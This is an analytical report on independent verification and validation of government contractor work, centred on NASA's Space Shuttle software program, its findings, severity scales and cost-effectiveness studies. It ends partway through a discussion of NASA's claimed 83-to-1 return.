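# Independent verification and validation of contractor work in government programs

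## Independent checks on contractors: the background

In independent verification and validation (IV&V), an organization separate from the developer checks a product, usually during development. Governments use it, along with review boards, visiting inspection teams and resident engineers, for purchases they cannot try out and return, such as rockets, space telescopes, weapons and the operation of nuclear sites.

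All of these checks address the buyer's limited knowledge of the product compared with the contractor's. The buyer is the government agency that pays for the work and accepts or rejects it. The contractor is the company or laboratory that designs, builds or operates the product, usually called the "developer" when the product is software. The contractor's engineers wrote the code and watched the tests, while most of what the buyer knows came from the contractor's own reports. The contractor also has a schedule to keep, a profit margin to protect and very often a follow-on contract to win. Its reports can be too optimistic even if nobody lies, because a manager may not mention a problem that they expect to fix within a month.

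Contractors employ their own quality staff, but *Verification and Validation Without Independence* (Arthur and Nance, 2000) argued that these checkers lose whenever quality conflicts with cost or schedule, because they and the developers answer, at some level, to the same manager. The paper is a work of advocacy, and on this point it relies on remarks by IT professionals about office politics. Still, most companies do have such a shared manager.

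The other reason for outside review is honest error. NASA reports from its own verification work that problems in the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station surfaced well into operations, although the agency's best engineers had worked on both. Wallace and Fujii (1989), in *Software Verification and Validation*, trace the practice to a mistake of this kind. In the early 1960s a Mariner space probe was lost with its Atlas booster because a misused hyphen caused the guidance software to compute steering commands from the wrong radar data. The Air Force then required independent review of the guidance equations and software for all its later mission-critical launches. NASA began independent checks of Shuttle software in 1988.

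### The basic terms

In this report, the verifier is the outside person or team that checks the work, whatever their official title. These titles can be confusing. NASA's *Software Assurance and Software Safety Standard* (2022), for example, calls the buyer the "acquirer", the developer the "provider", and the verifier the "IV&V Provider". An artifact is anything the developer produces that a verifier can examine, such as requirements, design documents, source code, test plans, and test results. For an AI model, artifacts would include its weights and logs.

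Verification means checking that a product meets its written requirements. Validation means checking that it does what its users need under real conditions, including where the requirements are wrong. NASA describes verification as showing that "you built it right" and validation as showing that "you built the right thing".

Suppose a buyer orders software to monitor the pressure in a fuel tank, and the written requirement is for an alarm above 300 pounds per square inch. A tester raises the simulated pressure to 301, the alarm sounds, and the software passes verification. But whoever wrote the requirement copied the figure from an older, stronger tank, and the new one bursts at 280. The software fails validation, and testing it against the requirement could not have revealed the error.

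Code can also depart from its specification and still be correct. *Defect evolution in a product line environment* (Zelkowitz and Rus, 2004), a study of the Shuttle's flight software, describes code that used a correct algorithm other than the one specified. The developer and verifier discussed it, and the code stayed unchanged. A committee on Shuttle software observed in the National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software* that engineers seldom separate verification from validation in practice. The distinction still matters because validation requires knowledge that the contract may not contain, such as a tank's actual strength.

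A finding is a problem that a verifier records, and it may turn out to be a defect, a documentation error or a misunderstanding. Zelkowitz and Rus report that on the Shuttle, the verifier's issue reports marked points that needed clarification. Serious ones became formal discrepancy reports, which the developer had to fix. Almost half became change requests for a later software release, and many others closed with no action. The number of findings therefore doesn't show how many defects a verifier found.

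### Three kinds of independence

Most of the field borrows from Standard 1012, which is maintained by the engineering society IEEE. The 2004 edition divides independence into three parts (IEEE, 2005).

*Technical independence* requires verifiers who have taken no part in the development and who form their own understanding of the problem and of how the product is meant to solve it. They use their own analysis and test tools where they can. If a separate tool would cost too much, as with a large simulation, they may share the developer's, but they also test it, since a fault in it could hide the same error from both developer and verifier.

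*Managerial independence* means that responsibility for the checking lies outside both the development organization and the program's management. The verifier chooses which parts of the system to examine, which techniques to use, what schedule to follow, and which problems to pursue. It reports its findings to the developer and program management at the same time, without needing the developer's approval first.

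*Financial independence* means that the developer does not control the verifier's budget. Otherwise a program in trouble can end the analysis without forbidding it, by moving the money to something more urgent.

IEEE has revised the standard three times since, and the current edition, IEEE (2025), covers hardware and whole systems as well as software. NASA still uses the three-part definition, in which IV&V is work by an organization "technically, managerially, and financially independent" of the developer.

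Few programs pay for all three in full. The table gives the common forms, with IEEE's rating of each kind of independence. The reporting lines follow the National Academies committee, except for the integrated form, which IEEE added in the 2004 edition. The "prime integrator" is the organization that manages development of the entire system, either the buyer or a contractor the buyer hires.

| Form | Who checks | To whom the verifier reports | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
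|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate company or government laboratory | A part of the buyer's organization with no direct role in the development | Rigorous | Conditional on nothing: rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | A separate company that the prime integrator selects | The prime integrator, who also directs the developers | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated | An outside organization working side by side with the developers | Management outside the development organization | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
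| Internal | The developer's own staff, preferably not those who built the product | A different level of management in the same company | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | The developer's own staff, attending the same inspections and reviews as the builders | The same level of management as the development team | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

The Navy's Trident submarine program used the classical form, in which one naval laboratory wrote the software and another checked it. The Shuttle program used the modified form. NASA acted as prime integrator, and the developers and verifiers were separate companies that reported to it at the same level. The developers also ran internal checks, so the modified and internal forms were both applied to the same code at the same time.

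IEEE counts the modified form as financially independent because the verifier has a separate budget. The National Academies committee, however, pointed out that the same office directs and funds both the verifier and the developers. The committee's reading seems more useful, because a separate budget protects the verifier from the developer but not from a program manager who controls both budgets and is short of money.

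Distance from the daily work has drawbacks as well as benefits, so the table is not a ranking from good to bad. The Air Force told the same committee that the farther a verifier is from that work, the longer its findings take to reach the people who could act on them. In-house verifiers already know the system. Embedded verifiers can raise a problem at the meeting where it arises, but they may also go along with a bad group decision without noticing. IEEE associates the classical form with software whose failure could cause deaths, the loss of a mission or very large financial losses, and accepts the modified form for software one level less critical.

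### Four arrangements

Independence describes whom the verifier answers to, but not what work the verifier does. Government programs have settled on four main arrangements for that work.

The verifier can follow development continuously, which is what IV&V usually means. NASA's software program is the best-known example. The verifier reads requirements, designs, code and test results as the developer produces them. NASA's *Independent Verification and Validation Technical Framework* (2023) sets out three questions for this work: whether the software will do what it is supposed to do, whether it will refrain from doing what it is not supposed to do, and whether it will respond as expected under adverse conditions. Most of the value comes from finding defects early, since a defect costs more to fix once the project has formally adopted the document or code that contains it. NASA accepts that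 no verifier can cover all of a project's software, so the parts to examine are chosen by risk assessment. On the Shuttle, for instance, the verifier concentrated on ascent and descent, and it mostly evaluated the developer's tests without running its own.

A review board is a panel of outside experts that examines a program at set points or after trouble, mostly through briefings, documents and interviews. NASA's boards convene for milestones such as the preliminary design review, the critical design review and the operational readiness review. They look at much more than software, covering technical approach, management, risk, cost and schedule. Under NASA's *Standing Review Board Handbook* (2023), members may make recommendations but may not impose requirements on a project or direct it. A board sees little of a project between milestones, and what it sees at a milestone is largely what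 the project has prepared. Auditors surveyed participants for the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Standing Review Board Practices* (2025), and the answers suggested that boards would benefit from more contact with projects and from getting data sooner.

Other teams inspect on site for a short period. They can walk the plant, open the records and question the people who do the work, none of which a briefing allows. They see the plant only as it is during the visit, and they may come only once. They rely on whatever records the contractor kept to learn what happened before the visit.

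Finally, government engineers can work permanently beside the contractor, as they have on Air Force rocket launches. They see the work every day, including test data, hardware and problems that nobody has written up yet. This arrangement gives them the fullest view of the work, but also the most regular contact with the people they are checking.

Real programs mix these approaches. The Shuttle's software verifiers followed development continuously and sat alongside the developers. NASA also has its software verifiers attend milestone reviews and present their own evaluation there.

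### Names that mislead

"Standing Review Board" is NASA's official term for a review board that keeps the same core members from one milestone to the next. NASA began formally requiring these boards in March 2007, when it reformed its governance after the loss of the Shuttle *Columbia*. Until then, a project might face several overlapping boards, and NASA admitted that these sometimes had more people than the project under review. The Defense Department runs comparable reviews under other names.

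"Tiger team" has no settled meaning. In one audit, the NASA Office of Inspector General defines it as a group of specialists, typically from outside a project, who help solve a hard technical problem or independently verify a solution to one. But the audit also describes a 2021 NASA tiger team that examined how the agency buys things and manages projects. The Energy Department's Tiger Teams inspected nuclear weapons sites. All of these were temporary groups of specialists with an urgent task, often on site. A reader cannot tell from the term alone whether a group was there to help the contractor or to check on it.

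The term "embedded" is also used inconsistently. In the IEEE scheme, an embedded verifier is an employee of the developer, so a government engineer stationed at the contractor's plant is not embedded in that sense. NASA once used the word for the entire Shuttle software process, including reviews by its own offices, a usage that the National Academies committee found "very confusing".

### Two questions for every case

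The same two questions apply to any of these checks, whatever its name: what did it catch or miss, and what did it require from the contractor?

The first question is hard to answer because not every finding is a defect, and a missed defect may stay unknown until something fails. Some of the benefit also never appears in a log. The Air Force told the National Academies committee that the mere presence of a capable verifier gave developers an incentive to work more carefully. That claim is plausible but difficult to test, and it comes from an agency that had chosen to pay for the verifiers.

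A verifier that is fully independent on paper may still depend on the developer for information. NASA expects its verifiers to form their own understanding of a project, but they do so from concept studies, operations concepts and requirements that the development team supplies. IEEE lists alternatives for verifiers who must assess reused software without the usual documents. One is black-box testing, in which the verifier feeds the software inputs and examines only the outputs, so it misses errors that do not show up there. Another is to review the developer's own test results, which IEEE concedes is "not a totally independent analysis".

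## How NASA's verification program examines flight software

NASA's software verification program began in the aftermath of the Space Shuttle *Challenger* accident in 1986. The presidential commission on the accident concentrated on its direct causes, but one member, the physicist Richard Feynman, argued in an appendix against a management suggestion to cut back expensive software tests. He reasoned that even a small change in one part of a program can cause errors in another. The commission also wanted outsiders to audit NASA's risk assessments, and the National Research Council convened a panel to do so. In January 1988 the panel reported that IBM both wrote the Shuttle's flight software and carried out its "independent" verification, with some checks by NASA's Johnson Space Center.

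The panel recommended giving the job to an organization outside the Shuttle program and outside the NASA centers that developed and operated the Shuttle. A House committee also called for independent verification, and in May 1988 NASA expanded an existing contract with another company, Intermetrics, to pay for 40 verifiers. This history comes from the National Research Council's *Independent Verification and Validation for Space Shuttle Flight Software* (1992). A later committee wrote that report when the team had shrunk to 24 people and NASA planned to end the work.

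Hiring Intermetrics separated the verifier from IBM, but not from the Shuttle program office. In February 1991 the General Accounting Office, which audits agencies for Congress, was still recommending that NASA move the verifier out of the program office's control. In 1997, according to Zelkowitz and Rus, NASA transferred management of the Shuttle work to its verification facility in Fairmont, West Virginia. The facility existed because Congress had instructed NASA to give West Virginia University $10 million for one, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Independent Verification and Validation Program* (2014). Construction finished in May 1994, and the facility has since become NASA's default verifier for all kinds of missions.

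### Which projects NASA checks

NASA requires IV&V only for its largest and riskiest projects. *SWE-141*, in the agency's software engineering handbook, sets out the criteria. All "Category 1" projects must have IV&V. These include human spaceflight projects, projects that cost more than $1 billion over their lifetime, and projects that carry significant radioactive material. "Category 2" covers projects costing between $250 million and $1 billion, plus cheaper ones that NASA considers a high priority, for instance because they use unproven technology. These need IV&V if their payload is in one of the two classes for which NASA tolerates the least risk.

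The heads of NASA's mission directorates, the divisions that run its missions, can add any other project to the verification program. Earlier editions of the rule gave this power to the chief of safety and mission assurance. The change looks like a small loss of independence, because the person who decides whether a borderline project needs a verifier is now also responsible for flying it.

The requirement applies from Key Decision Point A, an early review at which NASA judges whether a project is feasible enough to keep funding. Meeting the criteria does not guarantee funding for verification. In fiscal year 2014, NASA selected 17 projects but had money for only 13. A project left out must pay for the verification itself or obtain a waiver. The NASA Office of Inspector General found that the waiver process did not require projects to record the added risk in the database that NASA's safety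 specialists consult, and NASA agreed to correct this.

The Fairmont facility does the work unless NASA approves another provider. Sometimes NASA lets the contractor hire a third party, which is contractually answerable to the contractor. For these cases NASA developed a separate monitoring team, described in *8.06* of its handbook. The team's members attend meetings between the contractor and the verifier, read the verifier's plan and products, and check that findings reach the people who need them. They normally do no technical analysis, so they can tell NASA whether the verification is happening but little about the software.

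### How risk ranking sets the depth

A development team can outnumber its verifiers by orders of magnitude, so the verifiers begin by ranking the software's behaviors. They rate each behavior, and the components responsible for it, on how badly a software failure could affect safety or the mission (impact) and how likely the software is to contain undiscovered defects (likelihood).

On a planetary lander, for example, newly written code that fires the descent engines would rank high on both. Code that compresses photographs and has already flown on three missions would rank low. The verifier might follow the engine code from concept to test results and barely look at the photograph code.

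The verifier assesses security weaknesses in a similar way, considering whether an attacker could reach the flaw through any part of the mission system, including ground links and development laboratories, and whether the result would matter to the mission. A weakness that nobody could exploit in practice gets a low priority.

The verifier then writes an execution plan that lists the products it will examine, the methods and level of rigor it will use, and the standard NASA verification tasks it will leave out. The verifier negotiates the plan with the project, and the project's safety and mission assurance authority must concur.

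This conflicts slightly with managerial independence, under which verifiers choose their own targets. Some negotiation is unavoidable because the verifier has to fit its work around the project's schedule, but it also gives a project manager a chance to argue against examining a weak component. As a safeguard, NASA requires the verifier to base the scope on its own assessment of software risk. The plan can also change during development, which NASA calls "Follow The Risk". If the verifier finds many problems in a component that it had ranked low, it can move effort there.

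### From concept to code

The program's technical framework, NASA's *IVV 09-1* (2023), lists the verifier's objectives for each kind of artifact. Revision S took effect in August 2023. NASA organizes the objectives by goal rather than by project phase, so verifiers can work on several objectives at once.

The verifier first examines the concept documents, in which the project describes its chosen solution. It looks for false assumptions and checks whether the feasibility studies support the decisions the project based on them. The verifier also reviews reused software, since code that worked on one spacecraft may not suit another, and checks that the project has identified the hazards that software could cause or is meant to control.

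The verifier next examines the requirements as a set, because requirements that are reasonable individually can still contradict each other or leave a gap. NASA projects break high-level requirements into more detailed ones, and the verifier checks that the detailed requirements cover every high-level one and don't add unrequested capabilities. Each requirement must also be specific enough to test.

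The verifier then checks the design in the same way, confirming that it covers the requirements and adds nothing to them. The verifier also checks that the architecture is practical, that the interfaces with hardware and operators are detailed enough to build from, and that the design can tolerate faults. It confirms that the developer derived complex algorithms correctly and that the derivation is clear enough for later engineers to maintain the code.

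When examining source code, the verifier compares each component with the design and looks for undesired behavior, known types of security flaw and poor documentation. This stage also covers test results. If a result differs from the prediction, someone must understand why.

The verifier also reviews the test plans and procedures. It checks whether the chosen inputs fairly represent everything the software might receive, including invalid values, rare values and values at the edge of the permitted range. It examines any simulator used in the tests, since software can pass in a simulator that leaves out something important. When the developer changes the code, the verifier checks that the planned retests would reveal side effects elsewhere.

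NASA added an objective to this part in 2021, after verifiers had overlooked some requirements. The verifiers had concentrated on tests, but developers use analysis, inspection or demonstration instead to show that they have met certain requirements. Verifiers must now check the coverage of every requirement within their scope, whatever method the developer uses.

The work can continue after launch, when verifiers review operating procedures, training documents, software updates and the explanations for anything that went wrong in flight. At every stage they report problems to the project in technical issue memoranda. Colleagues within the program give the two most serious classes of issue an extra review before the project sees them. The extra review presumably prevents arguments over false alarms but briefly delays the most urgent findings.

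### What the three questions involve

NASA's three questions about software apply to all of these artifacts, but they call for different kinds of work.

Verifiers mostly use tracing to check whether the software will do what it should. They follow a requirement through the design and the code to a test that would fail if the developer had implemented it wrongly.

To check that the software will not do what it should not, the verifier traces in the opposite direction, starting from a piece of code and looking for the requirement it serves. Tests of required functions are a poor guide here, because software can perform all of them and also do something it should not. One Shuttle update changed the format of memory addresses, and programmers used address bits that the processor reserved for its own internal instructions. Running that code would have sent the program to unknown locations. The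 National Research Council credits the verifiers with five reports on the problem.

The third question, about adverse conditions, seems the hardest because there is no natural limit to what can go wrong, including failed sensors, operator mistakes, damaged hardware and combinations of these. Verifiers found errors that could have destroyed the Shuttle if the crew had needed its backup flight software while aborting an ascent. Such errors would not have affected a normal flight, so years of successful flights were little evidence that they were absent.

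### One finding on the Shuttle

The backup software also led to one of the longest-running findings in the Shuttle program. Four of the Shuttle's computers ran IBM's primary software, and a fifth ran the backup, which Rockwell wrote separately. In the early 1990s the verifier noticed that the requirements for the primary and backup software differed on aborting a mission. The backup's requirements did not specify certain points, so the two companies had implemented them differently.

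The verifier recorded such a problem in an issue tracking report, which it kept in its own database, separate from the developer's list of defects. It then gave the report a severity from 1 to 5. The definitions in the table come from Zelkowitz and Rus.

| Severity | Meaning | Usual handling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Could cause loss of control, an explosion or another hazard to the vehicle or crew | Address during the current release |
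| 2 | Could prevent the mission from meeting an objective, such as deploying a payload | Address during the current release |
| 3 | Visible to the crew, but no threat to safety or the mission | Waive for now, and request a change in a later release or add a note for users |
| 4 | Invisible to the crew; a trivial departure from requirements or a paperwork error | Correct when another change affects the same material |
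| 5 | Invisible to the crew; a matter of programming style or maintenance | Correct when another change affects the same material |

Severity described the worst consequence of an error regardless of its likelihood, but a suffix took likelihood into account. A report marked "1N" described a potentially deadly error that could arise only in circumstances the program had ruled out, for example because crew procedures forbade them. Zelkowitz and Rus group these reports with severity 3. That is reasonable as long as crews follow the procedures, but the count of plain severity 1 reports therefore leaves out some errors that could have killed a crew.

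Next, the verifier discussed the report with the developer. If they agreed that nothing needed to change, the verifier closed the report and recorded why. Sometimes the question was about a test, such as whether it covered a condition in the requirements. The developer then either ran the missing test or explained where the condition had already been tested.

Once a serious problem became a discrepancy report, the developer tracked it in its own system until someone fixed the code. Change requests for later releases went to a control board, which weighed each one against the other proposed changes and could accept it, reject it or postpone it again.

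About a third of reports concerned documents that did not match the software. These reports often stayed open until the developer had another reason to change the same module.

The delays were deliberate. Any change to the code could introduce a new error and required extensive retesting, so the program preferred to leave harmless mistakes alone. Closed reports of severity 1 to 3 had been open for an average of 284 days. About a quarter closed within 10 days, and one took 3,049 days. Zelkowitz and Rus argue that in most software projects that average would be a sign of poor defect removal, but that on the Shuttle it mattered more that nobody lost track of an issue. Their argument is convincing for typing errors in comments.

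It is less convincing for the mismatch over aborts. Two severity 1 reports on the mismatch were still open in mid-1999, although they closed soon afterwards. Open reports generally listed a possible resolution, so the delay may have been partly administrative. But the Shuttle flew many times in those years, and a severity 1 report could evidently stay open without grounding it.

At the end of each release, reviewers went through all the change requests and discrepancy reports. They checked that no open issue affected safety and that the changes had not activated dormant faults in the code. The verifier also assessed critical software changes before the flight readiness review and signed a Certification of Flight Readiness, which the Shuttle program required as part of its case that the mission could fly safely. By signing, the verifier confirmed that the program had traced and dealt with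 the critical issues raised during development, but could not show that no others existed.

It also relied heavily on tests that the verifier studied but seldom ran. After the developer had tested and delivered a release, NASA and other groups tested it further, often for another year before it flew.

The Intermetrics tools that the National Research Council describes were mainly for reading code. They traced how one piece of data depended on another, compared versions of the source code and located fixed memory addresses. Such tools can expose a contradiction or a missing test. The verifier would have depended largely on other people's tests to find faults that appear only when the program runs, such as two processes interfering with each other's timing.

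The verifier reviewed only some of the software's functions, 15 in 1988 and six by 1992. It examined changes to those functions at one of three levels, depending on the risk of the change and the available budget. At the lowest level, it analyzed the proposed change, its requirements and its risks, but not the code. At the middle level, it also analyzed the code and the developer's tests. At the highest, it added a complete analysis of the testing and a comparison with other implementations of the same function.

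### The program up to 2026

In May 2014 the program had 273 people, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General, far more than the 24 who checked the Shuttle in 1992. Of the 273, 224 worked for contractors and 44 were civil servants, so most of the people checking contractors' work were contractors themselves. Many worked in Fairmont, but about 80 worked elsewhere in the country, including 22 at four NASA centers. By then the program also paid for an independent testing capability, so verifiers no longer had to rely entirely on the developer's tests.

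Beard reported in *NASA responds to questions about budget cut for Fairmont IV&V facility* that the White House proposed cutting the program's funding by about two-thirds for fiscal year 2026 and keeping most of the remainder for Moon and Mars software. Congress instead kept NASA's total budget roughly level, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Trump FY2027 NASA Budget Supports Moon Missions, But Cuts Everything Else*. In April 2026, the House Science Committee's *A Review of the President's Budget Request* still listed the program's facility, now named for the mathematician Katherine Johnson, as one that NASA operates. The selection rules still cover human spaceflight, including the Artemis program to return astronauts to the Moon.

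The 2023 framework does not mention AI. NASA names autonomous spacecraft landing as a function that needs extra scrutiny, but a spacecraft can land itself using only conventional code, which a verifier can trace to written requirements.

A neural network would be much harder to fit into this process. Its behavior depends on numerical weights that come from training, not from an engineer working from a requirement. A verifier could examine the training data, the training procedure and the test results, but could not trace a requirement through the design to particular lines of code. Verifiers would probably have the most trouble with the second of NASA's questions, because they answer it largely by looking for code that no requirement calls for.

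## What software verification has caught and what it cost

Most of the evidence on whether independent verification works comes from the Space Shuttle. By the early 1990s, the Shuttle program office thought its flight software and its own checks on it were mature enough to do without an outside verifier. It agreed that the verifier had been useful, but planned to end the contract by October 1992 to save money. To review that plan, a National Research Council committee made the first count of problems that the verifier had caught and the rest of the program had missed.

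### The Shuttle errors counted in 1992

Since 1988, the verifiers had written or prompted 37 discrepancy reports. Twelve were severity 1, the class for potentially deadly errors, and three were severity 1N.

Four of the severity 1 reports concerned how the primary and backup software affected each other. One described a scenario that could have shut down all of the Shuttle's main engines. The other three described the errors that would have mattered in an aborted ascent. The committee thought IBM and Rockwell each had an incentive to consider only its own software.

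This is better evidence than a raw count of findings, because discrepancy reports describe actual errors that the program's other checks had missed. It doesn't establish how many accidents were prevented, because some of the errors may have been very unlikely to cause harm, and later testing might have exposed others before flight. The severity scale can also understate a problem. The five reports on misused memory addresses were rated only severity 4 or 5 because the fix involved only documentation and the compiler (the program that translates source code for the computer).

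For the National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993), NASA asked a committee to judge whether independent verification of the software was necessary, not how well Intermetrics was doing it. The committee found this restriction awkward because the case for independent verification depended partly on the verifiers' skill. It never estimated what share of the existing errors they caught. Some of the committee's statements drew objections, but it stood by them in the report and complained of a "parochial attitude" among the organizations involved.

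At least one serious error escaped everyone who checked the software. In May 1992 the crew of *Endeavour* was trying to reach and repair an Intelsat satellite when the routine that calculated the rendezvous firings failed to settle on an answer. The software stored the Shuttle's position and velocity more precisely than the limits used to bound the calculation. NASA nearly abandoned the rescue before ground controllers sent up a value that worked. A recent update that changed about 5% of the code had introduced the error.

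The verifiers cost $3.2 million a year, while NASA spent well over $100 million a year on maintaining and upgrading the flight software. Building *Endeavour* to replace *Challenger* had cost about $2 billion. At those prices, the verifiers would pay for themselves if they cut the yearly chance of losing an orbiter by about one in 600, even without counting the value of the crew's lives. The committee believed that nobody could accurately assess the risk of a software-related accident, so nobody could show that the verifiers reduced it by that much. But the required reduction is small, so the committee's advice to keep the verifiers seems sensible.

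### Eleven years of findings

Zelkowitz and Rus had far more data, with 777 issue reports that the verifier filed between 1988 and mid-1999. NASA's verification facility paid for the study through a subcontract, and the National Science Foundation provided further support. The verifier and the developer supplied the data. The paper's main conclusion, that verification had proved its value, favored the NASA facility, whose business was verification, though this doesn't make the numbers wrong.

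Of the 777 findings, 613 were minor (severity 4 or 5). The table shows what happened to the other 164.

| Severity | No change | Software corrected | Change proposed for a later release | Developer asked to run or explain a test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 7 | 1 | 18 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| 1N, 2N and 3 | 54 | 19 | 47 | 19 | 139 |
| Total | 64 | 25 | 55 | 20 | 164 |

Even among the most serious findings, those rated severity 1, only 80 (49%) led to a correction or a proposed change, and 64 led to none. Some of those 64 were still useful because they showed that a document was unclear.

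These figures are hard to reconcile with the 1992 count. The committee counted 12 severity 1 errors in the first four years, whereas Zelkowitz and Rus list only nine severity 1 findings in eleven years that led to a change. Part of the gap is probably because the committee's total included a subcontractor that checked the main engine software, which Zelkowitz and Rus left out. Some errors may also have gone straight into the developer's system without an issue report. The figure of 12 is probably best read as approximate.

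Zelkowitz and Rus also compared the verifier's findings with the developer's defect reports for ten releases. They could match 51 of the verifier's severity 1 to 3 findings to these releases, each to a single release. "Early" problems were found before the developer released the software to NASA, and "late" ones afterwards.

| When the problem came to light | Verifier's findings | Developer's defect reports | Verifier's findings per 100 developer reports |
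|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 24 | 886 | 2.7 |
| Late | 27 | 209 | 12.9 |

The late findings matter more, because the developer's remaining inspections and tests would probably catch most early errors anyway. An error found late has already passed those checks, and the software may fly within about a year, so it is more likely that nobody but the verifier would have found the error in time. Five of the severity 1 findings that led to a proposed change came at this late stage, and they are perhaps the strongest evidence in the study.

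The comparison is rough, however, because the verifier's figures include findings about the backup software and findings that led to no change, while the developer's reports cover only the primary software. The verifier's figures also exclude everything at severity 4 and 5, while the developer's reports are not filtered by severity. Zelkowitz and Rus put the late share at 15% to almost 25% for particular releases, but the share calculated from the totals for all ten releases is 13%.

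Another measure is the early detection rate, the share of defects found early. It rose unevenly from 71% in the first of the ten releases to 87% in the last. Dividing the developer's early reports by all of its reports gives almost exactly the same percentage for each release, so the measure tracks how early the developer found its own errors. Verifiers may have helped by making the developer more careful, but many other things could have helped too.

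### Nine errors before, one after

According to the paper, nine severity 1 errors flew in software from before 1988. Only one has flown in software released since, and it was in code that never ran.

Chance is an unlikely explanation. NASA produced about 12 releases before the verifier arrived and ten afterwards. If ten errors had fallen at random across those 22 releases, the later ten would have had one error or none only about 2% of the time.

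Other changes around the time the verifier arrived make its effect hard to isolate. The *Challenger* accident had grounded the fleet and led to several reviews of Shuttle safety. The software was also older. Early releases contained a lot of code that had never flown, whereas later ones changed only about 6% of the core code at a time.

People also had more time to find errors in old releases. By 1999 they had had about 16 years to find those in a 1983 release, compared with about a year for a 1998 release. The verifiers searched old code too. Of the 22 severity 1 and 2 findings that Zelkowitz and Rus traced through the releases, ten concerned code from before the first release the verifiers fully covered. If the verifiers found some of the nine flown errors this way, their work made the earlier period look worse.

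The Shuttle flew many more missions after 1988 than before, which counts in the verifier's favor. But the comparison leaves out severity 2 errors, so it would not include an error like the one on *Endeavour*, which threatened the rescue but not the crew.

Zelkowitz and Rus accept that other improvements might have affected how errors were found, but maintain that verification "definitely" had an impact. The individual findings support this, but the nine-to-one ratio is weak evidence of how large the impact was.

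By the late 1990s the verifier's budget was $3 million to $3.5 million a year, about 3% of what NASA spent on developing and assuring the Shuttle's software. At $3 million a year for eleven years, each of the 80 changes cost roughly $400,000. That may have been a bargain for software that flies a $2 billion vehicle with people on board, though it would be far too much for most software. Zelkowitz and Rus could not quantify the savings.

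### An experiment that went badly

NASA had already tried something similar on cheaper software, with poor results. Page's *Methodology Evaluation*, presented at a NASA workshop in 1981, describes the experiment. It took place at the Goddard Space Flight Center, where Computer Sciences Corporation wrote ground software for satellites. The projects were small, averaging eight staff-years of work and 57,000 lines of new code.

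Page, who worked for the company, compared two projects that had a verification team with two earlier projects without one. The team checked requirements and design, ran its own system tests, and reported every problem but fixed none. It averaged about one full-time person per project, and its work took 16% to 18% as much effort as development. Page used seven measures of success.

| Measure | Target | Result on the two verified projects |
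|---|---|---|
| Requirements errors, as a share of all errors | Down by half | Down 84% to 90% |
| Complex design errors, as a share of design errors | Down by half | 26% and 23%, against 23% and 18% on the earlier projects |
| Relative cost of fixing an error once acceptance testing had begun | Down 20% to 25% | Unchanged |
| System and acceptance testing, as a share of development cost | Lower than on the earlier projects | 26.6% and 31.1%, both slightly lower |
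| Share of errors found after acceptance testing had begun | Down by half | 15.6% and 17.5%, against 18.2% and 23.0% |
| Errors in operation | Below the average of 0.5 to 0.6 per thousand lines | Above the average |
| Development cost, excluding the verifiers | No more than the average of 1.7 staff-months per thousand lines | 2.2 staff-months |

The verifiers cleared up the requirements. Page counted only errors reported after coding began, so the drop means far fewer misunderstandings remained by then. But the software that went into operation was no better, and it cost about 85% more than the software from the two earlier projects.

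The 85% figure is somewhat misleading because the earlier projects took less effort than usual. The verified projects took 2.2 staff-months of development per thousand lines, plus nearly 0.4 for the verifiers. That total is about 50% more than the average of 1.7, which is still a large increase for no visible gain in quality.

Much of the extra cost was in development rather than in the verifiers' own hours. Page had expected that dealing with the verifiers would add about 10% to the developers' effort, but development cost about 30% more than average. Page called the experiment "a management headache". Both teams needed time on the same unreliable, overbooked computers, and the manager who oversaw them had twice as many complaints to settle.

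Four projects are too few to settle much, and nobody assigned the verifiers at random. The projects were also Goddard's first attempt at this method, and Page admitted many mistakes. Page still predicted, but had not shown, that verification would become cost-effective on ground projects of 10 to 12 staff-years and on flight software projects of five to six staff-years, where reliability mattered more.

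The verifiers also came from another part of Computer Sciences Corporation. This arrangement is close to what IEEE calls the internal form, so the experiment was not a fair test of fully independent verification. A separate company might have found more, but it would probably have slowed the developers down at least as much, since it would have needed the same explanations and computers.

### Two smaller studies

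A later experiment, funded by NASA's Langley Research Center, had more encouraging results. Two groups built software from the same requirements, but only one had verifiers. According to *Adding Value to the Software Development Process*, a 1998 Virginia Tech report by Arthur, Groener and colleagues, the group with verifiers found errors earlier and took significantly less time on average to remove them. Its finished software was also substantially more robust when tested for correct operation.

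Both groups worked from the same requirements, which removes one of the main weaknesses of Page's comparison, in which every project was different. But with only one group on each side, the better result could have come from better programmers. The large number of recorded faults does not solve this, because they all come from the same two groups. Zelkowitz and Rus, who found the results similar to their own, describe the study as small. Arthur also co-wrote *Verification and Validation Without Independence*, the paper that argued for outside checkers.

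The Langley and Goddard results may not really conflict. Both sets of verifiers cleared up problems early. The results differ on whether this improved the product, but Goddard's developers were short of computer time and working toward fixed launch dates.

In the other study, *A Case Study of IV&V Cost Effectiveness*, Neal, McCaugherty and colleagues (1997) examined a system for updating the Shuttle's flight parameters on launch day. They split 100 of the verifier's issue reports into 695 separate errors and recorded the development phase in which the verifier found each one.

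The system had nine components. For five of them, the verifier had the usual requirements and design documents and found 88% of the errors before coding began. For the other four, which lacked some or all of these documents, it found only 25% that early. For two of those four, it had nothing to examine until coding started. A verifier's usefulness in the early phases depends heavily on whether the developer writes these documents and hands them over.

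Neal and colleagues concluded that verification had reduced the system's lifetime cost, but their data don't establish this. They had no data on actual costs, error severity or errors from the operating phase, and no comparable system without a verifier. They also left out the errors the developer found. Their estimate of savings relied on other people's research into how much more it costs to fix an error later.

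Neal and colleagues saw it as a good sign that only 18 of the 695 errors turned up in integration and system testing. It could equally mean that the verifier found few of the errors that remained by then. McCaugherty worked for Intermetrics, the verifier, and the manager who assigned the reports to phases had also written many of them. Neal and colleagues disclosed most of the gaps in their data and called the study a first attempt.

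### The 83-to-1 return

NASA's boldest claim about verification relied on the same idea about late fixes. In a 2006 report, its verification facility estimated that $19 million of spending produced $1.6 billion in benefits that fiscal year, a return of 83 to 1. The essay *Rocket science and big money* reconstructs the calculation and shows why it fails.

The facility weighted each issue by how many times more it would supposedly cost to fix in operation than in the phase when the verifiers found it. Issues found in the requirements phase had a weight of 200. The verifiers had found 490 of these on the Shuttle and 304 on science missions.

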